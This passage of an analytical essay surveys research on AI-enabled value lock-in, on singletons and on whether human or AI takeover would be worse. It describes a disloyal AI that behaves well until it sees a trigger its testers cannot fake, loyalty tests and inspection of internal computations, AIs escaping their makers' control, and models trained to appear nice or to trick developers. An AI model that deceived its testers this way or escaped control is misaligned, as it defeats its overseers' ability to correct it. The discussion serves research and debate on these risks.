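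Finnveden and colleagues think people could probably solve this easier problem with enough time and investment. That helps a ruler who is already dominant and in no hurry, but not a project that has to align its AI within months to become dominant. In the discussion of their paper, they say that aligning an AI that quickly still looks hard.

### Protecting the record

A cosmic ray can cause a hardware error by flipping a bit, one of the zeros and ones in a computer's memory, and over a billion years many bits would flip. The simplest defence is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset any copy that differs from the majority.

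In reply to a reader, Finnveden and colleagues estimated how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. They used an error rate for ordinary memory, about 1.5 errors a day per hundred billion bits, and assumed that all copies are reset once a day to match the majority. A single copy of a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting that long without an error. With three copies, the majority goes wrong only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. Almost every bit would survive, but a petabyte has so many bits that there would still be over a million errors. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

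Fires and earthquakes destroy whole computers, so the calculation adds backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day and is replaced within a day, there is a 99.96% chance that at least one is working at every moment over the billion years. Five copies at each of five sites take up 25 times the original space. The same reader wondered whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for spare copies would lose out to a less cautious one. It would if it protected everything this way, but not if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

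Errors can also build up from one step to the next as a mind runs. To prevent this, the institution can perform each step on several machines and pass on the most common result. The chance of a wrong result falls exponentially as the number of machines rises, so for a computation of *w* operations, the number of machines per step grows in proportion to log *w*, and the total work in proportion to *w* log *w*. Going from a million operations to a trillion only about doubles the number of machines needed per step.

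These calculations assume that errors are independent. A meteorite that hits a computer damages all its bits at once, so the copies must be far apart, and anything that reaches every site could destroy them all. On this topic, Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about computer security. A hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might do worldwide damage if one ruler's systems ran everything.

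For the whole institution to have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, its chance of failing in any one year must be about 1 in 10 million. For a trillion years, it must be about 1 in 10 trillion. By comparison, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. Humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years if it faced only that risk.

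So the institution would have to be about ten times safer from all causes combined than humanity is from natural ones. Finnveden and colleagues think machines could make it that safe. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun, which kills plants and then animals. Computers could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the dust settled, and a biological plague could not infect them.

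### Learning without drifting

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but not that a program that learns will keep its goals. Value drift is a change in goals that the original goals would not endorse, and it can happen without any hardware error. A governing AI has to learn facts and find ways to handle new problems, and some of what it learns may change its goals. Human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments.

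If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, the institution would only have to protect the file. But people don't seem to store their values like that. They have many habits and intuitions that mix belief with desire, which is partly why Hanson doubts that Shulman's copies would stay alike. Finnveden and colleagues concede that future AI may resemble people in this respect, so they suggest ways for an institution to keep its goals even if the individual minds in it sometimes drift.

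For each new dilemma, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know. A misleading briefing could skew the answer, so the institution briefs several copies in different ways and lets some advise on how to brief the others. Then they all discuss the question. Asking them about every small decision would be too slow, so ordinary systems aim to do whatever this fuller process would recommend. The institution often resets the systems that don't need long memories. A researcher may need to think about a problem for years, but copies that have spent much less time on it can check each new idea before anyone uses it.

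A majority vote removes errors that are effectively random. Suppose that five copies judge a case and each independently has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 cases. But suppose that one case in 1,000 also involves an argument that fools every copy, because they all reason in the same way. The majority will then be wrong about once in 1,000 cases, and adding more copies wouldn't help.

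One reader illustrated this with a civilisation that had locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. An AI finds a convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that leads them to accept it, so they start producing something else. Finnveden and colleagues broadly agree that this could happen. They suggest repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many different people and AIs review it. They accept that if a civilisation wants to keep thinking about hard questions, the reliability of its thinking would remain an open question.

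Goals can also change because the concepts in them change. If a founder tells an AI to protect every citizen, and people later learn to copy minds, the AI has to decide whether a citizen and her copy are one citizen or two. The same instruction may now require something very different. Researchers call a severe case of this an ontological crisis, which Finnveden and colleagues say seems especially difficult to handle. Consulting fresh copies of the founder would probably help, but their answer may depend on how someone explains the new technology to them.

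The institution could also stage tests like those Shulman suggests for his copies. These tests work less well if a disloyal system is waiting for a signal that the testers can't fake. For example, it might behave well until someone shows it the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising any system that receives such an unprecedented input and inspecting its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to devote the resources could eventually develop AGI transparent enough for such inspection.

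### Rulers who do not die

Every human ruler eventually dies, and someone else takes power. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Finnveden and colleagues cite his argument, but they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age.

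These claims are compatible, because Caplan explains changes within a surviving regime, while Sandberg estimates how long one person stays in power. Most dictators evidently lose power before old age kills them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a dictator has an 8% chance each year of falling to a coup or some other political cause, and a 2% chance of dying. He rules for ten years on average. A cure for ageing and disease would raise that only to 12.5 years, while an army that never rebels would raise it to 50. With both, nothing in this example would end his rule. A ruler therefore gains far more from longer life if AI has already replaced the officers who might overthrow him.

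Forethought's essay describes a hypothetical Stalin who, in the 1950s, uploads himself or trains an AI to imitate him closely. He could then live indefinitely and, like Shulman's loyal worker, be copied to fill the Politburo, the police and the army.

A ruler who preferred to die could design his successors. MacAskill expects that most future beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship that chose its people's preferences would not have to spy on them, because they would sincerely approve of it. Choosing preferences could also stop a free society's morals from changing. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones have better views. If moral progress works the same way, it might stop once each generation could make the next agree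 with it.

An immortal ruler might still change his own mind, but MacAskill thinks technology could prevent this too. Uploads could edit their own beliefs and desires, and biological people might eventually be able to do the same by altering their brains. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, whatever the evidence. He could also give himself a desire to obey a certain teacher and a second desire to keep the first one, so that he would not want to undo the change.

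Hanson (2022) had already doubted that immortality would be enough to lock in values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values a great deal. Individual people change theirs within a lifetime, and even software, which never dies, "consistently rots". He adds that immortality doesn't bring power either, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing with one another.

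Some of Hanson's examples are stronger than others. Firms and nations change partly because their members are replaced, and a ruler with loyal AI could do without such members. Software usually degrades because the systems around it change, but an untouched copy of an old program still does what it always did. An untouched copy of a ruler's mind would also keep its values, but its knowledge of the world it had to judge would become increasingly outdated. Someone would have to brief it on everything that had happened since it was made, perhaps over a million years, and the briefing might change its values. Whether the software example counts against lock-in therefore depends on whether a mind can learn without its values drifting, which neither Hanson nor Finnveden and colleagues can settle yet.

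### From ten years to for ever

A new ruler wouldn't need all these methods at once, because it could secure its rule for longer and longer periods. In an example from Forethought's essay, a world government uses its first 10 years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So the point of no return may come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

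Whether a government can keep power for ever depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next 20 and 2.5% in the next 40, and that it keeps halving as the periods double in length. The government then has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. If the risk instead stays at 10% in every period, the chance of surviving the first 17 periods is only about 17%. Those periods add up to 1.3 million years, far longer than any government has lasted, but the government would still eventually fall. A ruler who wants to last for ever therefore has to keep reducing the risk from each period to the next.

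Goals can also become fixed gradually. A group that was reluctant to commit itself could start by making society stable in other ways, then spend centuries deciding what it wanted. Finnveden and colleagues note that there might be no clear moment of lock-in, even if the group's values ended up highly stable. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have achieved something similar. The liberal values in their constitution have lasted over two centuries in recognisable form. If the country develops superintelligence first and builds AI institutions around those values, the values could last far longer.

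### Can history settle?

Although civilisation has always been in flux, MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* that it may become fixed. He compares society to molten glass, which people can shape before it cools and sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from plasticity to rigidity.

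Forethought's essay answers the argument from history by comparing history to roulette, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The example shows only that a long period of change can end. The ball stops because of friction, so the comparison holds only if something similar will slow historical change.

Finnveden and colleagues therefore review what has destabilized past regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreigners can also cause change without going to war. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton that covered the whole world would face no foreign armies, and its people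 would have no other countries to envy.

New technology has changed values too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop at technological maturity, because there would be nothing important left to invent. They might matter less even before then, since a ruler with as many loyal AI systems as it wanted would be too far ahead for a powerless faction to overtake it with a new invention.

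Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he then named lock-in as one of the two weakest parts of his case. He called his earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and colleagues later wrote such a report, which grew partly out of an unfinished one by Riedel for Open Philanthropy.

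Karnofsky thinks technology could largely remove ageing, the turnover of generations, natural shocks and governments' inability to control everything. At the extreme, someone could run digital people in a virtual world that reset automatically whenever anything important changed. He is less sure that technology could remove war, because advanced societies could still attack one another. Competition between societies might end if one developer got far ahead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. Otherwise it might go on indefinitely.

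This doubt is more serious for lock-in in general than for lock-in under a singleton, because a singleton by definition has no rivals. For a singleton, the doubt is about whether one would arise at all. Karnofsky adds that even endless competition might be predictable, since the hardest-working and most aggressive beings could end up filling most of the galaxy. Finnveden and colleagues would count that as lock-in, even though nobody would have chosen it.

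An alien civilisation is the only rival that a ruler on Earth could not rule out. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and concludes that "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable society. The outcome of a meeting would depend on whether territory in space is easier to defend or to attack. If nobody could take occupied territory, each side might keep its own values. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space is expected to leave only the nearest few dozen galaxies within reach. An institution that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would never meet outsiders again.

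### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing values and fending off rivals and disasters solid, but they are less certain that AI systems would acquire the right goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they say they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate the internal drift it wanted to.

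They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% chance that this is feasible. The 20% figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers only feasibility. For such stability to happen, someone would also have to want it and get into a position to bring it about.

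They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want permanence. They mention the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to stop the worship of all gods but Aten, the sun disc, and built monuments, declaring in their names that they would stand for ever. After he died, the old religion slowly came back and people pulled many of the monuments down. He might have prevented this if he had been able to. People with milder aims could also want permanence, for instance to ensure that nobody ever used weapons capable of destroying civilisation.

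Self-interest might be enough to lead rulers towards lock-in. If AI made technology and politics change many times faster, human leaders could live through centuries' worth of upheaval in their own lifetimes. They might need a far more stable world just to survive and stay in office, and once they had built one, making it even more stable might take little extra effort. However, Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution that would keep pursuing a goal after its founders had changed their minds about it.

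MacAskill is more willing to predict. He points out that rulers have very often tried to destroy competing beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 they had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill also thinks well-meaning people might feel it was reckless to leave the future open, since fascists could take over later. In Forethought's essay he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction and AI takeover. His historical examples show that rulers often want to entrench themselves, but not that they would want to keep one set of goals for a million years.

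Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values could also become stable without anyone planning it, if technology had matured, people no longer died, and anyone could easily give AI any goal. AIs would also have to be equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals were. Otherwise, those whose goals made it easier to gain power would gradually displace the rest.

### The price of certainty

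An institution that cared only about avoiding drift could refuse to learn anything that might cause it, since minds that never encounter anything new have little reason to change. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it might first forbid its AI systems to consider dangerous arguments, then stop all progress in philosophy, and finally stop technological and social progress.

It isn't obvious how an institution could block every argument that exploits a flaw in its AIs' reasoning. When a reader raised this problem, Finnveden and colleagues answered that an unreasonably cautious institution could restrict most AIs to narrowly doing their jobs, let a few develop technology, and keep all of them from doing anything resembling philosophy. They added that this arrangement seemed like a bad idea.

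A reader also objected that calling lock-in feasible isn't very informative without saying how much value would be lost in achieving it. If the only method that worked destroyed 99% of the universe's potential value, that would matter more than the fact that it worked.

An institution might not be able to stop philosophy and keep technology. As the same reader pointed out, people often have to answer philosophical questions to use a new technology safely. An institution that wanted to copy minds, for instance, would have to decide whether it was wrong to delete the copies. If it refused to think about such questions, it would have to give up the technologies that raised them or use those technologies blindly.

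Stopping technological progress too early would leave the institution stuck on Earth. The sun will probably consume the planet in seven or eight billion years, which is less than 1% of a trillion years. A ruler could avoid this by allowing research until its spacecraft were good enough to leave, but until then it would risk the drift that stopping research was meant to prevent.

Stopping philosophy would also prevent the ruler from discovering that its goals were wrong. Finnveden and colleagues consider it possible that all institutions that kept thinking seriously about ethics would eventually act in much the same way, wherever they had started. This might happen if there are moral facts that careful thinkers tend to discover. Only institutions that refused to do some of that thinking could then keep very different values forever, and their founders would be the ones who had made the worst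 mistakes.

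## Whether the goals kept would be far from the best

A ruler that never changes its goals does no harm if the goals are excellent. The three singletons that Bostrom described in 2002 have bad goals for different reasons. His egoistic upload does not care whether the future goes well for anyone else. His intolerant world government wants to do right, but its religious or ethical convictions are mistaken. His flawed superintelligence has a goal its programmers never intended. Good moral advice might correct the government's convictions. The upload would probably ignore such advice, and the superintelligence would use it only to pursue its faulty goal.

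### How a well-meaning ruler could fail

Even a ruler who wants to do right might fall far short of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a peaceful, rich and contented civilisation could still lose most of its potential value through a single moral error. It might choose the wrong population size, mistreat digital minds, misunderstand what makes a life go well, share out the resources of space badly, or fix its values before thinking them through. It might also tolerate suffering it should have prevented, or ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Or it might fill the galaxy with nearly identical happy lives when variety also mattered. They expect the list is far from complete.

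A ruler who is wrong about how to value population size could fall far short of the best future. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value even if the person is glad to be alive. Suppose a ruler's resources could support either ten billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each, or a trillion people with 2 each. On the total view, the larger population is twice as good, at 2 trillion against 1 trillion. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 5, the smaller population is worth 950 billion and the larger one minus 3 trillion, which is worse than an empty world. If the critical-level view were right and the ruler chose the larger population, the subjects would all still be fairly happy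 and might never suspect a mistake.

The length of lives matters too. Shulman's copied workers, whom their group starts for one short task and then deletes, might enjoy every minute and still have lives too short to reach the threshold. Each extra copy would then make the world slightly worse. But if the copies together make up one long life, extra copies would make the world better, so the ruler also has to decide whether to count them as one life or many.

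The treatment of digital minds is harder still, because a ruler could give them too few rights or too many. If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds might suffer, or have much worse lives than they could have had. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. If death is bad in itself, and a digital mind dies whenever someone stops running it or alters it enough, then ordinary maintenance could kill enormous numbers of them. A ruler might therefore give digital minds full rights, including the vote. But they can multiply faster than people, so they would soon be the majority and control most of how society runs. If human values have some special importance, almost everything worthwhile could then disappear. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which of these views is correct, but they argue that there is often no safe option that most reasonable moral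 views would count as a great outcome.

A ruler may also benefit from getting such questions wrong. One concern is that people might train AI advisers in a biased way and so come to believe that digital beings are mere tools. A government that had staffed its police and civil service with digital minds would find this belief very useful. It could also design those minds never to complain.

Suppose there are ten such questions, and a wise ruler has an 80% chance of answering each correctly. If the answers are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is about 11%. A ruler with good judgement on one question probably has good judgement on others, so the chance would be higher. Some errors may also sacrifice little value, depending on how value adds up. A cautious ruler could hedge by giving ten moral theories a tenth of the galaxies each. That would avoid total failure, but if each theory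 implied that the other nine shares were almost worthless, it would also guarantee a loss of about 90% of the achievable value.

### Goals that are almost right

A programmer who writes down a superintelligence's goals could make all these mistakes and also accidentally leave something out. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, argued that one omission could be enough to make the future fall far short of the best. He imagined a mind that had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach.

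Such an omission might do little harm in a weak system. Exam results, for instance, are a reasonable guide to which pupils are learning when the pupils are ordinary children. But a system that could build any kind of being, and was maximizing exam results, would build one that did nothing except sit exams. The more possibilities a system can search, the more likely it is that the highest-scoring one is a case its designers never thought of, and a ruler that could rearrange a galaxy would have a great many to search.

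Yudkowsky claimed only that more than one kind of error could be fatal, not that every error is. The argument also applies mainly to a ruler that pursues its goal as far as possible. A ruler that stopped when things were good enough, or left most choices to its subjects, would do less damage with the same faulty list of values.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, gives a different reason for doubt. He expects AI to care about things that people would recognise, because the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both humans and machines learn, and he thinks machine learning research supports this. If he is right, an AI is unlikely to want something wholly alien. But it could still share most of our concepts and give one of them no weight, like the mind without boredom.

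If small differences in values would make the future so much worse, the differences between people should worry us too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips), describes a tendency in discussions of AI risk to count more and more agents as "misaligned", including humans. In this sense, an agent is misaligned if we can't trust it to remake the universe according to the values it would hold after reflection. Two friends who agree about almost everything today might each, after a million years of thought, build a universe the other would find nearly worthless. Anyone who accepts the argument from fragility should also fear a human dictator whose AI does exactly what he wants.

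Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, say it is far from obvious that developers should align AI with human preferences, since some people are sociopaths and sadists. An AI successfully aligned with a sadistic ruler's preferences would leave his subjects worse off.

### Would a superintelligent ruler find the right goals?

Many people think a superintelligent ruler would correct its own moral mistakes. A surprising number of early readers of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) expected even a global dictator to work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it, and mostly achieve it. This would require that moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent ruler could find them, and that finding them would change what the ruler wants.

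A singleton makes this easier in one respect, because only one mind has to be convinced of the right view, rather than most of the people with power in a free society. But if that mind goes wrong, nobody who holds the right view has any power of their own.

Superintelligence would help with moral reflection. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* suggests that human philosophy progresses slowly because our brains are poorly suited to it. Forethought expects that AI could simulate each person reflecting billions of times, for millions of years each time and from different starting assumptions. Some moral disputes would probably disappear. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society, and AI could help them find out who was right.

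But knowing what is right may not be enough to make a ruler want it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI that wanted only to count grains of sand could predict exactly what a wise person would conclude about ethics, and might use that prediction to persuade people to give it more sand.

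One objection to the orthogonality thesis is that understanding and caring may be inseparable. Perhaps a mind that fully grasped what pain is like could not remain indifferent to it, or perhaps real intelligence includes recognising moral reasons and responding to them. If so, the thesis is false in its general form, but the worry about singletons requires only that some superintelligent rulers could have bad goals. The thesis is only about what is possible, though, and how likely bad goals are depends on where the ruler came from and how it got its values.

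Forethought therefore asks whether people would converge on the right goals in practice. It answers separately for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, and anti-realism, the view that there are no such facts. If realism is true, careful thinkers are more likely to reach the same beliefs. But those beliefs may strike most people as strange or even alien, so a ruler may not want to act on them.

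A ruler's response to moral truth depends on whether moral belief automatically motivates action. If it does, he may prefer not to learn the truth, as many people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If it doesn't, he might learn the truth and carry on as before, like someone who accepts that he ought to give more but doesn't.

Forethought adds that advice from a wiser version of yourself may not persuade you. You might suspect that after years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify spending money on your partner's birthday present, and still buy it. Even if the wiser self explained its reasons, you might understand them no better than a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would understand online privacy. Much depends on whether the ruler wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it is best would switch to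 another cause if she learned that it did more good, while someone who just wants to help the poor would not. Forethought thinks most people today are more like the second person, since few act as if they were deeply ignorant about morality and eager to learn.

If anti-realism is true, there is no independent moral truth for the ruler to discover, and which outcome is "best" depends on whose standards are used. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. The ruler's choices would then be right by its own standards but probably wrong by yours. On a more sophisticated version, the best outcome is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection. The ruler would then be a good one by your standards only if ideal reflection would lead both of you to nearly the same preferences.

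Forethought thinks you and the ruler would be unlikely to reach the same goals through reflection, because reflection leaves too many choices open. Suppose you both became classical utilitarians and wanted as much happiness as possible. You would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. If only a narrow range of outcomes is close to the best, disagreeing only about which experience is best could lose most of the value. You would also have had to agree on how to reflect, including how much to trust first intuitions and how far to let arguments move you from your starting views.

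People already agree on the value of many things, such as health, wealth and freedom, but these are useful for almost any purpose. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters and one who thinks that only getting what you want matters will both build hospitals. Once everyone is healthy, their plans will diverge. The first might fill the world with beings in undifferentiated bliss who hardly want anything, which the second would see as having almost no value. Forethought compares this to two people who start walking from the same spot. After ten metres they are still close together whichever way each went, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction leaves them far apart.

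Past moral progress is only weak evidence that a ruler would keep improving. Part of it came from people demanding better treatment through protests and strikes, and part from outside pressure. In 1890, the leader of the Mormon Church received a revelation against plural marriage after intense pressure from the United States government, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. No outside government could put such pressure on a singleton, and digital workers built to like their work would never strike. Forethought also notes that people today naturally regard a trend towards their own values as progress.

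None of this makes convergence impossible, and the arguments made William MacAskill more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if we survive, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised the figure to almost 10%, then settled on 5–10%. These figures cover all futures in which we survive, including many without a singleton. Forethought places more hope in compromise between groups with different values than in everyone agreeing, but under a lone ruler, nobody else would have the power to bargain.

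### A ruler with more than it can spend

A selfish ruler who never changes its mind might still do little harm, because its wants may be small compared with the universe. Even a whole planet is a lot for one person, and a civilisation starting from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, according to Moorhouse and MacAskill. The ruler might take what it wants and leave the rest to others.

The argument is stronger if the ruler has mild goodwill. Suppose each extra galaxy it spends on itself brings it less satisfaction than the one before, while each galaxy it gives to others brings the same small satisfaction. It will spend galaxies on itself until the next one would please it more as a gift, and the number at which this happens does not depend on how many it owns. If that number is 1,000, a ruler with 20 billion galaxies keeps one in every 20 million and gives the rest away.

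Forethought accepts that very rich decision-makers would spend most of their resources on whatever they tire of most slowly, but doubts that this must be altruism. A ruler might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. He might collect galaxies as others collect coins, or never tire of building shrines to himself. Ideological goals can use just as many resources, since a ruler who believes in spreading one form of worship can keep building temples on more planets.

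Today's billionaires are some evidence that wealth alone doesn't make people generous. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion. With a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth, but they give only about $50 billion, or around 6% of that. They are imperfect stand-ins for a ruler of the universe, since they still compete with one another and some plan to give much more when they die. But they have long passed the point where more money would improve their daily lives.

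A ruler's pursuit of status could use up the resources that its comfort doesn't require. Only one person can have the largest monument, so a ruler who wants it has to keep building as long as a rival does. A singleton has no equal on Earth, which should reduce this kind of competition, but it could still want to outdo dead emperors or distant aliens, or to keep its subjects visibly below it.

Giving resources away would also create a security problem, because people who received a million galaxies could eventually build fleets in them. A ruler who means to stay supreme would therefore have to monitor how the new owners used their galaxies and keep the power to take them back. The ruler's subjects might still live very well under these conditions.

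A ruler with no goodwill has no reason to give anything away, even after satisfying all its own wants. It might leave the surplus galaxies empty, or turn them into fortifications, since even a tiny increase in safety would justify using a galaxy it has no other use for. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest for a moderately selfish ruler who cares a little about others and feels secure.

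An egoistic ruler might not find the best use of the galaxies or devote resources to it, but would leave room for other people to do so. A ruler with a grand vision for all the galaxies would leave much less room, so in some cases the egoist might do less harm.

### Which ruler would be worst?

The plausible rulers differ in how much goodwill they are likely to have. They include an uploaded person who has made himself superintelligent, a human dictator whose AI obeys him, and an AI that has escaped its makers' control. In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that takeover by AI would be less bad than takeover by humans.

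Davidson first compares how people and AI systems learn to behave. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever our ancestors could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers reward their models for being helpful, patient and honest, and can watch a model's behaviour far more closely than any parent can watch a child. In early 2025, Davidson judged existing models to be nicer than most people. But he notes that this training rewards AI only for appearing nice, and that developers may increasingly reward superhuman systems for tricking them.

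The right comparison, though, is between the AIs and people who would seize power and become rulers, rather than between typical AIs and people. Davidson thinks the values of future AIs are much more uncertain than those of people, so the worst AIs could be far worse than the worst people. In a made-up example, AIs' values score 70 on average and people's score 50, but the worst tenth of AIs score minus 100 and the worst tenth of people score 0. If only the worst tenth of each group ever seize power, a human ruler would be better than an AI ruler, even though AIs have the higher average.

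Davidson then partly withdraws this argument. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on whether it respects laws and other people's control than on what it would do with the power. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI accept human control, but the same training might still have given it kind aims, which it then pursued without permission.

Davidson also expects people who seize the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some might be sadistic or want revenge, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. This may be the strongest reason to prefer an AI takeover, because a ruler who wants others to suffer could make the future worse than extinction. An AI with strange goals could also cause suffering unintentionally, for example if its most efficient workers happened to feel pain. Moorhouse and MacAskill say little about such futures in *No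 Easy Eutopia* and its companion essays. In the April 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that they had left these futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought them very unlikely.

The best argument for a human dictator over an AI is that even a ruthless man usually likes some of the things most people like, such as friendship, love, games and stories. He also has experiences of his own, which an AI might not. Some of his cruelty may have been a way of gaining power, so he might behave better once he was secure and could have whatever he wanted. He could also use his AI to avoid foolish mistakes, which would remove one of the advantages Davidson gives to an AI ruler. One commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people had often discussed the question at the Center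 on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and that various LessWrong users had concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

The way developers train AI could also strengthen the case for the human. Davidson expects future systems to learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward them for getting the work done. They might acquire a strong drive to keep projects on schedule and use resources well, but very little kindness. Such an AI could organise the galaxy very efficiently but for no good purpose. Davidson still expects it to create large amounts of value, because some of its training would have rewarded kindness.

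*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more favourable to the AI, and argues that people who dismiss unaligned AI tend to picture a crude paperclip-maximiser. On the total utilitarian view, conscious AIs matter morally as people do, so a civilisation of them living well could be very valuable even if no human had planned it. But an AI can be conscious without wanting other conscious beings to exist. A happy machine that cared only about proving theorems might fill a galaxy with theorem-provers that feel nothing, and its own happiness would be worth very little compared with that of a galaxy full of conscious beings living well.

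Some of what such an AI did to achieve its goal might be good in itself, such as acquiring knowledge or building complex systems. Forethought doubts that this would produce much value. Someone who wants books in order to be well read will buy fewer than someone who wants as many as possible. Similarly, an AI that values knowledge only as a tool will stop learning when it knows enough to achieve its goal.

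The uploaded person begins with advantages over both the others. Nobody has to write his values down or train them into a machine, because he brings his own, and he has a human capacity for joy and sympathy. He could also think about ethics for thousands of subjective years in a short time. These advantages last only as long as his mind stays human. Each time he redesigns it he may alter his values, and a superintelligent upload would have nobody wiser to tell him that he had changed. A dictator who kept his biological brain and consulted a well-aligned AI would at least have a second opinion, unless he had chosen an AI that always agreed with him, just as politicians often choose advisers who agree with them.

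On one theory, total wellbeing is what matters, and having a truly good experience tends to convince you that it is good. Even a selfish upload could then bring about a very good future. He might find the best experiences by looking for pleasure, and fill the universe with copies of himself enjoying them. Forethought takes this theory seriously but doesn't think we should be confident in it. The best experiences may also be so alien that the upload couldn't have them and remain himself, just as a bat couldn't know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. If he were purely selfish, he would then have no reason to create them.

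How much better a human ruler would be than an AI depends on how widely minds would agree after reflection. If almost no minds would converge, another person's ideal universe may be nearly as worthless to you as an AI's. If people, aliens and AIs would mostly converge, an AI ruler that reflected and acted on its conclusions could do as well as a human one. A human ruler has a great advantage only in the middle case, where people converge with one another but AIs do not converge with them. Forethought notes that many people hold this middle view but considers it the least plausible of the three, because shared human nature seems too weak to guide everyone to such a narrow target.

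This weakens the case for preferring a human ruler to an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would be better. On present evidence, the ruler's character matters more than whether it is a human or an AI. I would rank a kind person with good AI advisers above most AIs that had escaped control, and such an AI above a sadist. But I wouldn't expect the people most eager to rule the world to be kind.

### Goals fixed before reflection

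The timing of lock-in matters most for a ruler that wants to do whatever is best. Take the ruler with ten moral questions to answer. If reflection raised its chance of getting each one right from 80% to 98%, its chance of getting all ten right would rise from about 11% to about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a sincere ruler could lose by making its first opinions permanent. Unless something makes the ruler decide early, this case gives much less support to the claim that a singleton's goals would be far from the best.

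An egoist gains less from waiting, because he is not trying to find out what is best. He might soften over time, or become generous out of boredom, but we can't count on either. A misaligned AI may even have a reason to prevent reflection from changing its goal, since it would then stop pursuing its present one. For these two rulers, most of the damage could happen when they gain power, whether or not anyone then locks in their goals.

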